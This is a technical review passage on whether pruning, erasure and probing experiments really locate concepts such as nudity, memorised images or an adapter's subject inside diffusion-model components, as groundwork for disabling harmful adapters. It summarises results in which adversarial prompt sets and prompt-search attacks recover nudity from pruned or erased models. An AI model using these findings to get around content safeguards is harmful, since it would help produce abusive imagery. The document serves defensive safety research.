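Adding the third block improved content and weakened style in all four kinds of scene, so the block isn't an independent store for backgrounds that users can add without affecting style. It also gave the adapter more trainable weights. To show that the block's position matters, Hu would need to compare it with an equally large block elsewhere in the U-Net.

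### Pruning one type of module at a time

The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is one of the few to compare types of module directly by their effect on images. They wanted to know how much each weight w contributes to a concept. Testing hundreds of millions of weights one at a time would take far too long, so they estimated the effect of setting each one to zero:

effect of removing w ≈ w · ∂J/∂w

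J measures how strongly the model expresses the concept, and ∂J/∂w is how fast J changes with the weight w. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 gets a score of 1. For erasing, the researchers based J on the difference between the noise the model predicts when prompted with the concept's name and the noise it predicts with an empty prompt. They set at most the top-scoring 0.1% of weights in each row to zero, in one type of module at a time.

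| Module pruned | Images recognised as the target | Images recognised as other objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Feed-forward | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual connections | 19.0% | 20.9% |

Pruning feed-forward layers gave by far the cleanest removal. The target almost disappeared, and recognition of other objects fell by only seven percentage points. Pruning cross-attention did much more damage to other objects and still left a quarter of the targets recognisable, including 62% of golf balls.

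Cross-attention may still be important. If the same cross-attention weights help generate many objects, removing them will harm all of those objects, and this damage will count as evidence against locating any one of them in cross-attention. The scores are also estimates for small changes, and they may be less accurate for some modules than for others. A control that prunes the same number of randomly chosen weights from each module would show how much of the damage is unrelated to the concept.

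The researchers also tried to erase nudity by zeroing up to 0.075% of the weights. Across about 4,700 prompts, a detector found 43 exposed body parts, down from 798. FID improved slightly, from 14.1 to 12.4, and the CLIP score hardly changed. Detections fell less in some other models, by 87% in SDXL, 69% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 64% in Stable Diffusion 2.1. None of these results compare types of module, so they don't show whether feed-forward layers matter most for nudity, as they did for golf balls and churches.

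In robustness tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks that used the pruned model's weights to search for prompts still produced nudity 68% to 69% of the time. The pruned weights were important for responding to ordinary prompts, but the model could still draw nudity without them. This suggests that knowledge of nudity is not localised in a small number of weights, although the researchers consider their results confirmation that it is.

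Some weights also suppress a concept. Zeroing the 0.1% of weights with the most negative scores raised detections from 798 to 991. An adapter could contain such components too. If so, closing a gate on them would make the subject appear more often, and averaging positive and negative effects over a whole block could make the block look irrelevant.

### Erasing concepts from different layers

Gandikota and colleagues compared cross-attention with the rest of the U-Net in another way. Instead of setting weights to zero, they fine-tuned the model to avoid a concept and restricted which weights could change. The fine-tuned model learns to match this target when it receives the concept's name c:

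ε_target = ε(no prompt) − η · [ε(c) − ε(no prompt)]

Each ε is the original model's noise prediction, and η is the erasing strength. The bracketed term is how much the concept word changes that prediction, so the model learns to move the image away from the concept when someone asks for it.

When the researchers changed only cross-attention, the model stopped imitating Van Gogh if the prompt named him, and other painters' styles changed little. When they changed everything except cross-attention, other painters' styles also lost some of their character. They preferred the second method for removing nudity, because many of their test prompts lead to nude images without mentioning nudity. It reduced nudity detections from 796 to 134.

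This comparison might suggest that cross-attention holds the link to a word while the other layers hold the visual concept. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) supports that view, reporting that fine-tuning the other layers removed more nudity than fine-tuning cross-attention, regardless of how strict the nudity detector was. But *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) found that a different training objective removed much more nudity than the original one while still changing only cross-attention. The original objective therefore caused at least part of the earlier failure.

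Erasure experiments show where training can block a concept, which may be far from where the model stores it. A change in cross-attention could stop the word "nude" from reaching the rest of the U-Net while leaving intact everything the U-Net has learned about bodies. Many later methods also edit only cross-attention, including most of those that *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses for comparison. We can't tell from their success whether editing other layers would have worked as well.

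Closing a harmful adapter's cross-attention gates may make its subject disappear when the prompt contains the trigger word. But the feed-forward updates may still hold the subject's appearance, and another prompt may bring it out. A platform that wanted to disable the adapter by deleting its cross-attention updates would first have to test many indirect prompts.

### A comparison with language models

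Feed-forward layers also appear important in ablations of a language-model adapter. Ward and colleagues trained a rank-one adapter that improved the mathematical and scientific reasoning of Qwen-2.5-32B. The adapter had 192 components in the feed-forward layers (which language-model papers call MLP layers) and 256 in the attention layers. When they removed one component at a time, the feed-forward ones had a much larger effect on the model's output.

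With all the attention updates removed, the model did worse than with the whole adapter but still better than the base model. With all the feed-forward updates removed instead, it did badly on all three benchmarks and scored below the base model on one.

The score fell below the base model's, so removing the feed-forward updates did more than take away their contribution. With every gate closed, the model would have matched the base model, so the attention updates must have lowered the score without the feed-forward updates. The feed-forward matrices are also larger than the attention matrices, so each of their updates had more trainable weights.

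We also can't assume that image adapters work the same way. A language model has no separate text encoder that passes it a prompt through cross-attention, and solving equations is very different from drawing a face. Researchers could easily repeat the experiment for image adapters by training rank-one adapters on harmless subjects, closing either all the attention gates or all the feed-forward gates, and counting how many images still show the subject.

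### Deleting singular components of cross-attention

Researchers can also remove single directions within a matrix. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* for the part of cross-attention that turns words into visual features. In each attention head, this part is the value projection followed by the output projection. Their product is a single matrix, the output-value circuit, which is the same at every position in the image.

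They split the matrix for every head into singular components, whose input directions lie in the space of text vectors. To find the components for a concept, they compared pairs of prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style", and scored each component as

score = σ · (projection of the concept prompt − projection of the plain prompt)

where σ is the component's strength and a projection is how far the prompt's average text vector points along its input direction. Suppose a component with a strength of 10 has projections of 0.21 and 0.20, while one with a strength of 4 has projections of 0.30 and 0.05. The first scores 0.1 and the second scores 1, so the weaker component matters more for the concept. In the real model, too, high-scoring components were spread across the range of strengths and were not just the strongest ones.

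The researchers ranked the components from all heads together and set the highest-scoring ones to zero. Removing the top 15% to 20% eliminated the concepts they tried, including nudity, while removing more than 30% could spoil the images in general. They also tried keeping only the selected components, which left patterns in the painter's style without a scene when the concept was a painter, and whole human figures when it was nudity.

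They measured the effect on nudity with five sets of prompts, most of them written to get around safety measures. This test removed the top 20% of components from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the share of prompts that led to detected nudity, with the shortest prompts of the Ring-A-Bell set as one example of that set:

| Prompt set | Original model | Components removed |
|---|---|---|
| I2P | 25.0% | 4.2% |
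| UnlearnDiffAtk | 50.7% | 8.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 68.1% | 17.6% |
| P4D | 69.8% | 18.5% |
| Ring-A-Bell, shortest prompts | 97.9% | 41.1% |

The components clearly affect nudity in the generated images. The model was not fine-tuned, so new training can't have taught it to avoid nudity. Changing cross-attention alone can remove a good deal of nudity, but two in five of the hardest prompts still produced it.

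It is less clear how specific the components are to nudity. One in five is a lot to remove, and the benchmark doesn't compare this with removing a random fifth, or a fifth chosen for another concept. If removing a random fifth reduced nudity half as much, general disruption would explain a good part of the effect. The researchers did check quality on 1,000 ordinary captions, where their method kept a competitive balance between removal and CLIP score.

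These components come from a base model that has learned thousands of concepts. An adapter trained on one subject could be simpler, with much of what it learned in the leading piece of each update. The u1 detector suggests that this piece identifies the subject, but not that the model needs it. To test this, researchers could delete only σ1u1v1ᵀ from every value-projection update in a bird adapter, regenerate the same images, and compare the results with those from deleting weaker pieces of the same total size. If the model still drew birds as well after the first deletion as after the second, u1 would be useful for identifying the subject but not necessary for drawing it.

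### When researchers can't generate the images

For CSAM, most researchers can't run any of these tests, because even attempting to generate the images is illegal in many places. A careful ablation makes this worse because it needs a new set of images for each component. With 16 cross-attention blocks and 100 prompts, it would require 1,600 images in addition to those from the complete adapter and the base model.

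Authorised organisations could replace part of the test by measuring activations without decoding images, as Gaussian probing does. They would run the model on fixed noise with an empty prompt three times: with the whole adapter, with one gate closed, and with every gate closed. If h is the average activation at some recording point, the share of the adapter's effect that remains is

r = (h_gate − h_base) · (h_full − h_base) / ‖h_full − h_base‖²

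A value of 1 means that closing the gate left the effect in that direction intact, and 0 means that it removed the effect. If the complete adapter shifts two activations by 4 and 3, and closing one gate changes those shifts to 1 and 3, then r = (1 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 25 = 0.52, so about half of the effect remains.

This number covers everything the adapter does, including changes in style or contrast unrelated to the harmful subject. To get closer to the target score, researchers could train a linear classifier on activations from harmful adapters and similar harmless ones, then measure how much closing each gate lowers the classifier's output. Classifiers for unrelated subjects could stand in for the second score. For quality, researchers could check whether the activations stay within the range that ordinary adapters produce. Activations outside that range would suggest that closing the gate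 had disrupted the model and that the classifiers' outputs therefore meant little.

Recording at the mid-block would understate the decoder's importance, because the decoder runs after the mid-block. The final noise prediction is a fairer recording point, because every part of the U-Net can influence it at every step.

Testing 16 blocks and the complete adapter with 512 noise latents and 30 steps takes about 261,000 runs of the denoising network per adapter. This is 17 times as many as ordinary Gaussian probing takes with the same settings, but it is manageable for a small collection of adapters.

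The empty prompt is the biggest limitation, because closing a cross-attention gate could seem to have no effect in an adapter that responds only to a trigger word. Adding the trigger would make the test more informative, but the final latent would then contain almost everything in the finished picture. Skipping the decoder might make little legal difference, so even an authorised organisation would need to check that its permission covers producing that latent.

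Activations also can't show whether a person would see the concept in the image. To check how well activations predict this, researchers could take several hundred lawful, harmless adapters and rank the blocks by their effect on activations, then by their effect on images. If the two rankings usually agreed, including for subjects left out when choosing the recording point, the activation test would be a reasonable substitute for the image test on harmful adapters. If the rankings agreed for birds but not for faces, researchers would have little reason to trust the activation test for CSAM.

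## Why locating a signal does not reveal the mechanism

If a classifier can identify an adapter's subject from one component, it is tempting to conclude that this component produces the subject in the images. Africa and colleagues suggest, for example, that the leading output direction u1 might help to suppress a concept as well as detect it, though they leave this to future work. Getting from a component that a classifier can read to one that a platform could usefully delete takes four assumptions:

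1. The model uses the information that the classifier reads.
2. No other component can do the same job.
3. If the subject disappears for the tested prompts, other prompts won't bring it back.
4. Editing works best in the place where the model stores the subject.

All four can fail, although most of the evidence comes from base models and language models, not from image adapters.

### Readable information can go unused

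The u1 detector could identify the subject of an adapter that does almost nothing. If we multiplied every update in an adapter trained on children's faces by one millionth, the adapted model would draw practically the same images as the base model. But u1 would not change, because it records only a direction. The same is true for a single block, so a classifier that uses u1 can't distinguish an update that transforms the image from one that hardly affects it.

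Ordinary training can leave a readable update in a block that has little influence. At each step, the optimiser changes every trainable matrix in a direction that should reduce the error on the training images, even if the reduction is tiny. Adam and AdamW, the optimisers in the u1 benchmark, also scale up small gradients, so a block with little influence can still end up with a large update. The direction of that update depends on the training images, and this dependence may be enough for a classifier to read the update.

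In FLUX, the blocks that reveal a subject may contribute little to drawing it. The u1 detector identifies subjects almost perfectly from the 19 double-stream blocks, yet when Yang and colleagues changed the prompt at those same blocks, none of the images followed the new prompt.

The two results are compatible, but they don't establish this, because the experiments differ in important ways:

- Africa and colleagues read adapters for FLUX.1-schnell, one version of FLUX, while Yang and colleagues ran their prompt test on a base model with no adapter. Training might make an adapted model depend on blocks that the base model hardly uses for choosing objects.
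- Changing the prompt changes the text vectors but not the weights. An adapter can also change the weights that process image positions in these blocks, which could alter the picture whatever the text is.
- The old prompt's text returned at block 20, which cancelled any effect that the first 19 blocks had through the text.

Yang and colleagues trained adapters that changed only the single-stream blocks and still learned a picture's subject, so double-stream updates aren't always necessary. An ordinary adapter that updates both kinds of block may still use both sets of updates. Closing the gates on the double-stream updates, as proposed earlier, would show whether it does. If the subject appeared just as often afterwards, the classifier would be detecting information that the model doesn't need in order to generate the subject.

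### Several components can each be enough

Even if the model uses the information in one component, other components may hold it too. In the comparison of target modules, subjects could be identified almost perfectly from cross-attention updates alone or feed-forward updates alone. The same was true of single double-stream blocks of FLUX. A high score therefore does not show that a component is responsible for the subject, because the same argument would apply to each of the 19 blocks. As in the earlier example with two modules, a component can be sufficient without being necessary.

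Changing a model while it runs doesn't necessarily reveal the mechanism. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) looked for the parts of the language model Alpaca-7B that control whether its answers are truthful. Following an earlier method, they trained a classifier on the activations of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to separate truthful answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers.

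They then steered the model by adding a "truthful" direction to the activations of those heads. This made the answers more truthful, while the same procedure at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. They repeated the random choice 16 times, and the selected heads clearly worked better. By the usual standards, this would be good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

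The result changed when Wang and Veitch used a better edit. They trained a rank-one LoRA update that could act only through the chosen heads, instead of calculating a direction from the activations. Random heads then often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the effect of unrestricted fine-tuning. The first comparison was unfair because it used the same activations to select the heads and to calculate the direction of the edit. Where the classifier was inaccurate, the calculated direction was probably poor too.

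Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the fine-tuned model, although none of the five had a highly accurate classifier. Truthfulness could therefore also be controlled from heads other than those where it was easiest to read.

A trained edit shows what a head can do after training, which may differ from its normal role. The selected heads could still matter when the unedited model answers a question. Restricting training doesn't avoid this problem, but closing an adapter's gate does, because it only removes a change the adapter already contains.

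### The dispute over memorised images

Stable Diffusion can reproduce some of its training images almost exactly, usually because they appeared many times in the training data. Two papers from 2024 located this memorisation in small sets of weights. Researchers, including everyone who wrote one of the two papers, later challenged that conclusion.

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the neurons responsible for individual memorised images, where a neuron is one output of a value projection in cross-attention. Their method, NeMo, selects neurons that respond unusually strongly to a memorised image's prompt. It switches them off, then turns them back on one at a time to find which ones the model relies on to reproduce the image.

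For images that the model copied exactly, NeMo traced the copying to a median of four neurons, and in 28 cases to a single neuron. Switching off these neurons lowered the score for similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, where a score above 0.7 usually indicates a copy. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80.

This is strong evidence that the neurons matter for those prompts, but they probably don't contain the images. Each neuron has only 768 input weights, yet two neurons in the first cross-attention layer accounted for 17% of the exact copies. One was associated with people and the other with several podcast covers. So few weights seem unlikely to hold the details of so many pictures. Hintersdorf and colleagues similarly explained that the neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the U-Net then carry it out.

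In *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024), Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues searched the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for weights linked to memorisation. They adapted Wanda, a pruning method that scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input. They selected the weights that scored in the top 1% of their matrix row and scored higher for memorised prompts than for an empty prompt.

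Ten groups of ten prompts led to heavily overlapping sets of weights. Setting the weights from one group to zero also reduced copying for prompts outside that group. Chavhan and colleagues concluded that memorisation occupies a small shared part of the model.

They tested this further by fine-tuning the model on a set that contained 100 images repeated 50 times each. An extraction test found eight of the images in the fine-tuned model's output before pruning and none afterwards. But the test used only ordinary prompts, so it couldn't show whether the pruned model would copy the images in response to other inputs.

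In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could still reproduce memorised images after pruning. Ordinary prompts reproduced 20% of the images with NeMo and none with the Wanda-based method, but other inputs still reproduced 99% and 72%, respectively. Inputs of the same kind did not reproduce images that the model hadn't memorised, so the copies came from the model, not the inputs.

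### Different inputs select different weights

Kowalczuk and colleagues then asked whether the pruning methods would find the same weights if they started from a different input. They collected 100 inputs that reproduced one image and compared them with 100 ordinary prompts for different memorised images. If a fixed set of weights stored the image, the inputs that produced it should have had more similar effects inside the model than the prompts for different images.

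In the layers that NeMo searches, activations differed about as much between inputs for the same image as between prompts for different images. In the layers that the Wanda-based method searches, activations were slightly more alike when the inputs were for the same image, but they still varied considerably.

The researchers also ran both methods on every input and measured how much the selected weights overlapped between pairs of inputs. Overlap is the number of weights selected for both inputs divided by the number selected for either, so 1 means identical selections.

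| Method | Overlap between inputs for one image |
|---|---|
| Wanda-based | Below 0.6 in most layers |
| NeMo, first layer | About 0.6 |
| NeMo, other six layers | Above 0.8 |

NeMo's high scores are misleading because Kowalczuk and colleagues counted two empty selections as a perfect match. NeMo selected no neurons in three of the seven layers, and most of the neurons it selected were in the first layer.

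With both methods, the weights found for one image overlapped about as much as the weights found for different images. This also helps explain Chavhan and colleagues' earlier result. Their method may find weights that respond to memorised prompts in general, which would overlap whichever images the researchers chose. Such weights could help reduce copying, but they wouldn't be where any particular image is stored.

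Kowalczuk and colleagues also point out that the two methods disagree, since NeMo selects weights in four of its seven layers while the Wanda-based method selects some in every layer. This is weaker evidence because NeMo examines cross-attention layers and the Wanda-based method examines feed-forward layers, so they could never have selected the same weights. The Wanda-based method also starts with the top 1% of every row, so it will select weights in almost any layer.

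The results don't rule out local storage, because different inputs might take different routes to a small common store that neither method examines. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared activations across the whole U-Net and found similar variety everywhere, but they compared them only at the first denoising step.

Kowalczuk and colleagues' attempts to remove memorised images also leave open whether memorisation is spread out or held in a small store. Pruning 10% of the feed-forward weights instead of 1% worked, but it badly damaged the model's other images. Fine-tuning the entire model left only 2% of the memorised images recoverable and did no measurable harm to image quality. They take this as evidence that memorisation is spread out. But fine-tuning every weight would also change a small store, wherever it was, so the result fits both views.

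### From memorised images to adapters

These experiments cover single images in older base models, mainly Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a smaller test on 2.0. Researchers still use 1.4 because there is a large public list of prompts that make it produce memorised images. Newer models were trained on data with fewer duplicates, and FLUX has a different architecture.

An adapter's subject is usually broader than one image. Kowalczuk and colleagues stress this difference, and found that two methods for erasing concepts failed to remove individual images. A child's apparent age or a genus of birds can appear in countless pictures and follow from many prompts, so it might be spread across more components than one memorised photograph. But an adapter is small and often has only one subject, which might concentrate it in fewer components. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on adapters.

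Disabling a component may only break the link between a trigger word and the subject. Researchers working with harmless subjects could test for this by repeating the search for important components with descriptions, paraphrases and related words. A component that matters for all of them is more likely to be part of how the model draws the subject.

### Finding a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether locating information in a language model helps to change it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They scored each layer with causal tracing, the restoration test described earlier for the U-Net, and then edited the feed-forward weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer.

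Edits were not reliably more successful in layers with stronger causal tracing results, though they should be if tracing finds where the model stores a fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method, the correlation between tracing strength and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

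Those percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. The edits had an average success score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. Still, the researchers found the same pattern with other editing methods, measures of success and models. When they designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, tracing did help to predict success, but the choice of layer was still far more important.

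The high success rate means that an edit can override a fact in a layer where tracing finds little sign of it. A change in one layer can redirect the answer while the original information stays where it was. Successful editing is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stores the fact, and knowing where a fact is stored may not help much in choosing which layer to edit. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, similarly found that no single set of weights has to change for a model to forget something.

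Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree about causal tracing but are more optimistic about localisation. They edited facts about which sport an athlete plays and separated the layers that look up the sport from the later components that turn it into an answer. They found the lookup layers by training classifiers to identify the sport from the activations and noting where accuracy rose quickly.

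Editing only the lookup layers produced more durable edits than editing the components that causal tracing selected, even when the same number of weights was edited. The original answer was harder to recover with multiple-choice questions or by retraining on some of the edited facts. Guo and colleagues suggest that methods based on the final output tend to select the components that express a fact, so editing those components leaves the fact in place.

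Reading information helped in this case, but the researchers were looking for where it first appeared in the running model and had a theory of what each stage did. An ablation of adapter weights usually doesn't trace where information first appears, and it usually isn't guided by such a theory. A comparable study of adapters would separate the components that recognise a trigger word from those that supply the subject's appearance, then test whether removing the second group works for a wider range of prompts than removing the first.

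### Tests where the right answer is known

In all these studies, nobody knew in advance where the information was. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this in *LACUNA* by choosing the location themselves. They taught two language models the personal details of six groups of invented people, and let each group's data change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied methods for forgetting three of the groups, and measured whether the methods had changed the weights assigned to those groups.

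For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise existing method had an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. Yet its answers looked almost as good as those of a simple method that had been given the true locations and scored 0.915. After the researchers retrained the models on other people's details, the method with the true locations leaked the fewest of the email addresses it was meant to remove. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the two methods were equally resistant to this retraining.

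Knowing where information is stored can help, but a convincing change in a model's answers doesn't show that someone has found the right place. The experiment's main limitation is that it forced the information into chosen weights, whereas ordinary training may spread it more widely.

The same design would work for image adapters. Researchers could train adapters on two harmless subjects at once, updating only the U-Net's encoder on pictures of birds and only its decoder on pictures of cars. They could then test whether each kind of ablation located the subjects in the correct halves. If a method failed this test, there would be little reason to trust it to locate subjects in ordinary adapters.

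How cleanly a model can forget also depends on more than location. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) keeps the data and the forgetting methods fixed and varies only the model. With all three methods tested, models that keep different kinds of knowledge more separate lose less of what they should retain. Two blocks of an adapter could be equally important for drawing a subject, but deleting one might do much more damage than deleting the other because it also handles faces or lighting.

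### Directions that only seem to matter

Researchers can also intervene on a single direction within a component. They run the model on two inputs and copy the activations along that direction from the first run into the second. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for? (2023)* argues that even if the second run's output changes to match the first input, the model may not represent the difference between the inputs along that direction.

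Suppose a toy model receives 1 if a picture should contain a bird and 0 if not, and has three internal activations. The first copies the input, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0. The third also copies the input. The output is twice the second activation plus the third, so normally only the third carries the information to the output.

Now take a run with no bird and copy in activations from a run with a bird:

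| What the researcher copies | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First activation | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second activation | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal between the first and second | (½, ½, 0) | 1 |
| Third activation | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

Copying along the diagonal makes the bird appear, although the model normally uses neither of the two activations involved. The first activation differs between the runs, and the second can affect the output. Because the diagonal combines them, copying along it changes the second activation according to the difference in the first, which never happens in an ordinary run. The paper recommends distrusting the result if the effect vanishes when researchers copy only the part of the direction that later layers can read. In the example, that part is the second activation, and copying it alone does nothing.

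Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would consider good. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov et al. acknowledge part of the difficulty, since the misleading direction in their toy example can look meaningful when the same activations are described with different axes. The two groups disagree about what counts as an illusion, but the example still shows that an effect along a direction does not establish that the model normally uses that direction.

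The u1 vectors could contain a similar mixture. If the output projection after the value projection nearly cancels part of u1, that part can help a classifier but has little effect on the image.

Researchers could check this without generating anything. For each attention head, they would multiply the value update by the matching part of the output projection, compute the leading output direction of the product, and refit the classifier. A large fall in AUROC would suggest that much of the readable signal lies in directions the layer discards. If AUROC stayed about the same, the signal would pass through the layer, but later layers might still not use it.

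### The claims that each result supports

The table assumes that researchers have ruled out the training recipe, dataset identity and general damage to the model as explanations.

| Result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A classifier identifies the subject from component C alone | C's weights contain enough information to distinguish the tested subjects |
| A classifier does equally well without C | The other components contain enough information for this classifier |
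| A classifier fails with C alone | This classifier can't read the subject from C with the available examples |
| Closing C's gate makes the subject disappear | The adapted model needs C's update to draw the subject from the tested prompts |
| Closing C's gate has no effect | The rest of the adapter is enough for the tested prompts |
| The subject appears with only C's gate open | C's update and the base model are together enough for the tested prompts |
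| An adapter trained only in C learns the subject | C can store what the base model lacks for drawing the subject |
| Changing the prompt only in C changes the image | Text entering at C can influence the image in the base model |
| A trained edit in C changes the output | C is one place from which someone can control the output |
| Copying activations along a direction changes the output | The direction can affect the output, whether or not the model normally uses it |
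| The subject stays absent across varied prompts and after retraining on other material | The removal withstands the kinds of test that the researchers tried |
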